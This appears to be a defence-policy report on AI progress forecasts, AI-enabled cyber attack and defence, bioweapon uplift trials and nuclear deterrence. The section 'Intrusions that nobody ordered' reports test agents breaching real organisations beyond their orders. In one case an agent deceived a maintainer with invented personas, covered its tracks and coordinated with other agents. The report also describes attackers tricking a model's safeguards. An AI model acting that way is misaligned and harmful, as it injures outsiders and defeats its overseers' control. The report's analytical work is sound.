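Naam's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and METR's from Anthropic, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Both could be right if AI is improving fastest at well-specified tasks and more slowly at messier ones. Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

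### Forecasts and their definitions

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

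Other forecasters give later dates for different events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has questions on two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The easier kind mostly requires a system to pass written tests and a video-game test, and the harder kind also requires it to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI and reports a median 80 per cent chance that it will exist before 2100. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a forecast by Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders.

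| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
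| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If before 2100, median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

The forecasts differ partly because they define the milestone differently. AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms good lawyers, managers and teachers. But the second and last rows describe fairly similar systems, and their forecasts are still about twenty years apart. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures predate METR's assessment, so they may have changed since.

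Recent history gives some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd by his own assessment. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months took six to eighteen. However, 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who predict test scores well may not be as good at predicting when AI can replace researchers.

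The AI Futures Project infers from METR's report that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, although three months earlier, even under its most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues have since tried several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share much of their data, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about itself. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

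### Why the spread matters more than the median

Suppose five of a ministry's advisers expect a capability in 2028 and five expect it in 2048. The median is 2038, which none of them predicted. A new defence timed for 2038 would be ten years late if the first group is right, and its equipment would be ten years old when the threat appears if the second group is right.

Two advisers can also agree on a median of 2040 and still have reason to plan differently, if one sees a 20 per cent chance of the capability by 2030 and the other sees a 1 per cent chance. In the earlier worked example, a cheap hedge was worth buying at any probability above about 3 per cent. If both are planning for 2030, the first should buy it and the second should not. The chance of an early arrival determines what the ministry must do now, and it cannot be worked out from the median.

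Forecasters also revise their medians faster than a ministry can redesign its forces. In April 2026, after three months of new evidence, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mengesha and colleagues argue that planners must use the whole range of forecasts throughout their work instead of following the most likely one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi applies the same idea to self-improvement. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

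### How much warning a government would get

A government that tracked only released models could have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that public models show at most a single jump, and that the faster trend appears only when internal models are included. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October and had not released them when METR reported in November.

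Developers promise to watch for dangerous changes themselves, but their warnings may come late. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If so, the public found out almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had invited outside reviewers. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm when a company has crossed one.

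Once a developer has a new capability, other people usually get it within months. The Cipher Brief reported that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models in general are about four months behind. For cyber tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates the lag at four to seven months. These figures are averages over tests, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly.

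Suppose a company finishes a model in July that is very good at breaking into networks and releases it in November. If an open-weight model matches it four to seven months after release, criminals can download that model between March and June. A government that learns of the company's model in November has four to seven months to prepare. A government with access to the company's tests in July has eight to eleven months. In this example, inspecting unreleased models adds four months of warning without requiring a new weapon or sensor.

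But some threats could arise before an open-weight model has the same capabilities. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. An AI system that escapes its operators' control could do harm before its developer releases it. A foreign government could also use a model that it never releases. Carlos Perez, a director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China has models outsiders cannot examine, so the real gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. A government might first learn of such a capability when it is used in an attack.

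Self-improvement would also shorten the time between one threat and the next. If a ministry expects a year between AI that finds software flaws and AI that runs a whole cyber campaign, doubling the pace of progress would cut that to six months. Other developers might still take as long to match each new model, but each one would be a larger step in ability.

Even the longest warning in the example, eleven months, is much too short for most defence programmes, because the American budget process alone usually takes longer. In four to seven months, a ministry can install patches, withdraw network access, move specialists to new posts and use contracts it has already signed. It can also open a software service, as the Pentagon did with GenAI.mil. It cannot train a large cyber force or replace a fleet's electronics in that time, so it would have to start that work before the warning came.

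Governments could get more warning if companies regularly shared data on AI's part in research. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly share, including how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Some companies already publish parts of this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure does not show how much faster OpenAI's research became. A government that received such figures every month could compare them with the company's progress, and might see AI increasingly speeding up its own development before a new model reached the public. It would still need its intelligence services to learn what was happening in Chinese laboratories.

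## Whether AI gives cyber attackers the advantage

An attacker can use a new AI model within days of getting it, and defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that AI helps attackers most against old, exposed or neglected systems, and governments have many of those. There is much less public evidence about networks with alert security staff, which are the networks that matter most to a defence ministry.

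### What becomes cheaper at each stage

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from scanning the target to controlling its network. These stages fit into four broader ones: reconnaissance, entry, movement and effect.

During reconnaissance, the attacker looks for computers reachable from the internet and for people worth deceiving. AI agents can do this across thousands of organisations at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that AI agents can find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. A defender can run the same search with full access to its own systems, but it will miss any computer it has forgotten it owns.

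Most attackers get in by unsophisticated means. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote access service, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. AI can write persuasive messages and try weak passwords at almost no cost. The best defence against both is passkeys, which don't need AI. They replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, so users have no password to give away in response to a deceptive message, however well written.

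Once inside, the intruder has to understand an unfamiliar network, gain higher privileges and reach the machines that matter. This used to take scarce expertise, and AI agents have improved most visibly at these tasks. The defender knows the network better and can use AI to read activity records that no human has time for, but false alarms limit the benefit. If a network produces ten million events a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff have to deal with a thousand false alerts a day.

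AI probably helps attackers least with damaging machinery. An agent can copy or delete files quickly, but damaging a turbine takes detailed knowledge of that turbine and its safety equipment. AI can help the defender work out what the intruder changed, but the defender still needs a spare transformer to replace a damaged one.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that in the attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026, AI tools gave attackers speed, persistence and low cost, but nothing else that ordinary criminals lacked. The best models can do much more in tests.

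### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, centred on industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

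Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in about another quarter. The first success on the industrial network is better evidence of improvement.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave results between 4.1 and 5 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly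 because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Neither simulated network had active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance of detection, and detection always ended the attack, about 19 per cent of attacks would get through unnoticed. A model that succeeds in 60 per cent of undefended attempts would then succeed in about 12 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of detection at each step, it would succeed in about 43 per cent. How well AI agents avoid detection, and how quickly defenders react, may therefore matter as much as the skills AISI measured.

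AISI has since built harder networks with advice from the NCSC. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which is the network of a fictional research company. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection against malicious software. The designers did not plant a route through it. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research section.

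Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised and tested their own techniques, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

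The defences were still incomplete. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was there to respond to alerts. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is reasonable for the models' skill on an undefended network, but they might do worse against people trying to stop them.

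Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "and perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him pointing out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. Real companies also have old equipment, careless users and forgotten changes to settings.

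The price of each attempt may matter as much as the success rate. A million dollars buys almost 6,000 attempts at $168 each. If only 1 per cent worked against real networks, the attacker would get into about 60 of them for less than $17,000 each, not counting staff and equipment. That would satisfy a criminal who doesn't care which company pays, but not an armed force that needs to get into one particular air defence network, because every failed attempt could warn the defender.

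### People who use AI to attack

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first large case of AI-run espionage. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people intervened at a handful of decision points. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

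The case showed that safeguards in a commercial model can fail against a patient user, and that a state could already hand over most of an operation to AI. It gave less evidence of AI's capability, since the operation failed to breach most of its targets. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would have let outsiders check its account.

Booz Allen Hamilton mentions a later campaign in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The firm sells cyber services to the US government and uses such incidents to argue for more spending on attack and defence.

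Attackers no longer need help from a commercial model. Since September 2026 the NCSC has seen several break-ins and service disruptions involving autonomous security-testing tools, some of them free to download. The attackers mostly tried weak passwords and looked for exposed interfaces.

On 26 November a cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took online services down as a precaution but kept paying benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack", according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. Neither explained whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Until investigators publish more, the case is better evidence that a government department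 can keep making essential payments during an attack than of what AI can do.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen Hamilton says the agents escaped their test environment and exploited previously unknown flaws. METR's brief investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

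The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Anthropic reported similar cases on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Five days after Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed another case, found by its testing partner Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

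AISI had its own incident during the test that Schneier cited, in which 10 of 122 runs were unauthorised. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the fullest public account of how one of these cases developed. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

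Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed.

These incidents were at most a partial loss of control. AISI shut everything down within an hour of discovering the problem, and no agent resisted. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Even a quick shutdown may come too late if detection takes that long.

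AISI then measured the behaviour in a full simulation, where no outsiders could be harmed. It reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that others install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters were off for this test too, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Still, the more capable model exceeded its instructions more often, so a ministry cannot assume that the next version will behave better.

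OpenAI treats misuse and unauthorised action as separate dangers in its assessment of Astra. A ministry should do the same when it buys AI agents for its own cyber units. Background checks and strict logins keep hostile people away from an agent, but they don't stop an agent from exceeding its orders while working for an authorised officer. To guard against that, the ministry needs to limit what the agent can access and have someone monitor it while it works.

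### Working out who is responsible

Investigators attribute cyber attacks partly by recognising the attacker's tools and habits. Suppose they initially think a rival state and a criminal group are equally likely to be responsible, then find a program that the state uses in 80 per cent of its attacks and the criminals use in 10 per cent. The probability that the state is responsible rises from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent. If they instead find a free AI tool that both use equally often, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

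Defenders must now also consider that nobody may have ordered an attack. An intrusion by 700 cooperating agents would normally suggest a large organisation with a purpose. The one at Hugging Face came from a test, and the agents' goal was of no strategic interest to anyone. If the target had been a Chinese military network, it would have been days before OpenAI could tell Washington or Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

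AI companies' records of what their models do can sometimes make attribution easier. Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the hackers had used its service. But attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with a company, and Haigh expects open models with skills like Astra's to appear during 2027.

Attribution is still possible without such records. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says that hostile states were behind three quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Intelligence agencies can use informants and intercepted messages as well as code. Gathering this evidence takes time, however, and an AI-run attack may be over in hours. A government can restore its systems without knowing who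 attacked them, but before retaliating it has to wait for better evidence or risk punishing the wrong country for a laboratory's mistake.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

One argument for expecting defenders to win is that they have better access to the software. A software company has its own source code, can test a program before anyone uses it, and can fix a flaw for every customer at once. If its AI finds most of the flaws that an attacker's AI would find, the attacker has few left to use. AI developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it released the model in April 2026, and AISI wrote soon afterwards that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI has used models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems.

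A software flaw stays open until the people who run the software install the fix, and publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. Suppose AI helps a supplier fix 100 flaws a year instead of 20. A bank that installs each fix within a day is much safer. A power station that can install fixes only during its annual shutdown waits six months on average for each one, so attackers can learn about 100 unfixed flaws each year instead of 20, which may leave the station less safe.

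Defence ministries have many systems like the power station's. A warship may have to wait until it returns to port to be patched, and engineers must check that a software change has not made an aircraft unsafe to fly. ITPro describes old systems in the energy sector that were not designed to connect to the internet. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A ministry can disconnect an old payroll server more easily than a radar that has to share data with the rest of the force.

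Defenders are also at a disadvantage when they have many machines to protect. If a ministry has 1,000 machines exposed to the internet and secures each with 99 per cent reliability, about ten remain vulnerable. Human hackers with limited time might never try those ten, but an AI agent that is cheap to run can try all 1,000. Reducing the number of exposed machines may therefore help more than raising the reliability to 99.5 per cent.

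The published evidence does not yet show a general collapse of defences. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, compared with 204 the year before. But the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks it describes began in September, after the count ended. UA.News reports that those attackers used weak passwords and badly protected interfaces, which an organisation can fix without waiting for a supplier, and did not need unpatched flaws. By 2028, however, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI on a large scale to exploit known flaws in old technology.

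Encryption could be a harder problem. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in the first week of December 2026, the US National Security Agency called discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. If AI finds a weakness in a widely used encryption method, the defender has to replace that method in every radio, satellite link and weapon that uses it, rather than change a few settings. Even then, the defender cannot protect messages that an enemy has already recorded.

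Over a few decades, defenders may gain the advantage as AI-checked software replaces old code. That would help a new company much sooner than a navy. A submarine that enters service in 2030 with equipment designed ten years earlier could spend much of its life in the period when attackers can still find flaws in old code. Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore depends partly on how quickly an organisation can change its systems, which a ministry can measure without forecasting AI progress.

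### A disarming first strike

Mitre's wonder weapon is "a splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the target unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. That goes far beyond breaking into a network, and Mitre does not analyse whether it is feasible.

The attacker would first need a nearly complete list of targets, including the enemy's cyber units, their reserve equipment, the contractors who could replace them and any access the enemy already has to the attacker's networks. AI could help compile the list. Mail.ru, relaying another outlet's report, describes American plans to automate reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks so that the United States could disrupt them in a conflict. But an agent can map only what it can reach or infer, so it may never find a laptop in a safe or a team that has moved abroad.

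Next, the attacker would have to get in and stay hidden until the chosen day. Defenders replace machines, change passwords and install fixes, which can remove an attacker's access even when they suspect nothing. If an attacker has 50 footholds and each has a 2 per cent chance of being lost in any week, about 30 will remain after six months. One discovery may also lead the defender to search for the rest. AI agents could keep creating new footholds, but each intrusion is another chance of detection.

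An attack meant to prevent retaliation must work almost perfectly. If the enemy has 50 separate means of retaliation and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all 50 is under 8 per cent, and two or three will probably survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of disabling all 50, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance against each one.

This calculation assumes that one failure does not affect the chance of another. If all 50 run the same software, a single flaw might disable all of them, so the chance of complete success could be close to 95 per cent. An AI system that found such a flaw would make disabling all 50 much more plausible. A defender can guard against this by keeping some of its means of retaliation on different software, with different suppliers and no permanent connection to the others.

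Attackers also cannot predict effects reliably, because they have to rehearse on a copy of the target, and the copy may be wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a small network that it controlled completely, and still did not notice the faulty router setting. An attacker who tries to reproduce an enemy's network from outside will make more mistakes. The mistake in Zero Energy happened to help the models, which suggests that a capable agent could adapt to some surprises. But adapting takes time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a disarming strike has to succeed against all its targets before the enemy can respond.

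Malicious software can also spread further than the attacker intends. Western governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, which first spread through Ukrainian accounting software but then crippled companies around the world, including Maersk. An attacker that shares suppliers, banks or internet services with its enemy could therefore damage itself.

Finally, the attacker must know that the strike has worked and will keep working. If a network goes silent, its owner may have lost it or only disconnected it. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power supply, crews restored electricity within hours. A victim that recovers its cyber units after a week can retaliate then. Even if it never recovers them, it can still use its missiles and aircraft, unless the attacker has also disabled the systems that command them.

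Judging by what AI agents have demonstrated so far, a cyber attack therefore looks unlikely to disarm an enemy completely and for long, especially one with varied systems and good backups. Temporary disruption is much more plausible. An attacker that disrupted ports, railways and military supply networks for three days might gain enough time to seize an island or move an army. A ministry can test its readiness for this now by disconnecting its main networks during an exercise and timing how long its forces take to communicate, move supplies and respond.

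## Whether AI will produce new weapons or weaken nuclear deterrence

A country that loses its cyber units in a surprise attack can still retaliate with missiles and aircraft. AI would be far more dangerous if it could stop those too, or if it let small groups make weapons that only states can make now. The evidence on these possibilities is very uneven. Researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology in a controlled trial, and the war in Ukraine shows some effects of drones and targeting software on conventional forces. The evidence on nuclear deterrence is little more than engineering arguments and Cold War history, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's submarines.

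### Biological and chemical weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience a set of tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

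Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

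Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without it. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the plausible range includes no effect.

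Yet leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Unlike the specialists who write those tests, who can usually tell when an answer is wrong, the beginners often could not. For one task, they sent in their first orders sooner than the other group but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

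Developers' own assessments cover more capable users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The reported uplift is compatible with the trial, because a well-resourced group has trained scientists who can spot a bad answer, and Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models the beginners used. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared.

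A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. They did not test chemistry. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models or automated equipment. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and its own laboratories in the early 1990s. It killed people with a nerve agent, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. A reliable AI adviser might help a group like that more than it would help a beginner working alone.

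Generous and colleagues admit they have found no satisfactory answer to wide access to such weapons. They mention model safeguards (which they call notoriously brittle), stronger efforts to keep dangerous materials from attackers, and a distributed system for delivering medical countermeasures quickly. The delivery system would also help in a natural epidemic.

### Numbers, hiding and command

AI could favour some kinds of conventional army over others. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, breaks war into four basic contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

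ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND report's example of 300 excellent robotic fighters against 950 cheap ones, where each excellent fighter is nine times as lethal as a cheap one. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. The excellent force scores 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap one scores 950², or 902,500, so the cheap force wins. It could also cost less. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

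The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If the battle is a series of duels, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The excellent force then scores 2,700 against 950 and destroys the whole cheap force while losing about 106 aircraft. Distance also matters, since a drone that can cross a front line in Ukraine may lack the range to be useful over the Pacific.

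The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that cheap, accurate weapons work. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian airbases and destroyed or damaged strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. There is less evidence that AI-run swarms work. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2024 that people piloted most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, over a radio link. Both sides have since used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or steer themselves over the last stretch, which makes jamming less effective. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge project may show whether larger groups of drones can fight together without constant instructions.

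Another advantage of cheap drones for a ministry that doesn't know what AI will do is that it can replace them with something different after a few years, whereas it must keep a submarine for decades. The RAND researchers warn that armed forces could lose this advantage by adding expensive features to every robot.

AI can also search far more images and signals than human analysts can, and some strategists quoted in Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) conclude that "there will be nowhere to hide". The RAND researchers disagree. They expect "fog of war machines", an idea War on the Rocks described in 2019. These AI systems would plan deception using decoys, fake radio traffic and real movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage.

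The researchers support this with a result from computer science. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, one of a class that no known method always solves quickly. This supports their case less than it seems to, because delivery companies routinely find good routes even though finding the best one is also NP-hard. Their simpler point, that no AI system can analyse information it does not have, is more persuasive. Crude deception can also work. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

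The RAND researchers expect armed forces with AI to keep the present compromise in command, in which senior officers set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it, rather than let a single headquarters direct everything or every unit fight alone. For example, a unit at a river may know that the bridge is down, while only headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming by another road. AI helps both think faster, but they still can't share what they know if the enemy is jamming their radios.

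### Finding the weapons meant to survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The United States relies on submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, and Britain on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) warns that AI might pinpoint mobile launchers and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can be detected, which could give one state complete dominance.

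Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably hold. They explained why in an interview recorded for 80,000 Hours that November. But Pimpale, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), thinks a country with a large lead in AI could have a realistic chance of a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

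Submarines are the hardest target because radar hardly penetrates seawater, sound travels through it unpredictably, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI might help find them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can pick up a submarine's wake in some conditions. Pimpale suggests also using satellites with lasers that can see up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow what the satellites find. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance. The defender can also respond, for instance with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

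Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, but the US Columbia class has to stay hidden until late in the century. Submarines have been temporarily vulnerable before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, though it could never have destroyed them all at once.

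If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one survives is therefore about 65 per cent. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

The chances of destroying each submarine may not be independent, however. One weakness might expose every submarine of the same design, as it might with cyber units that all run the same software. If the attacker relies on a single method that has a 90 per cent chance of working against all ten submarines, it still destroys nine on average, but the probability that at least one survives is only 10 per cent. A navy can guard against this by varying its submarines' depths, patrol areas and equipment. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol,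 so under the same assumption that submarine has a 10 per cent chance of surviving even without a shared weakness.

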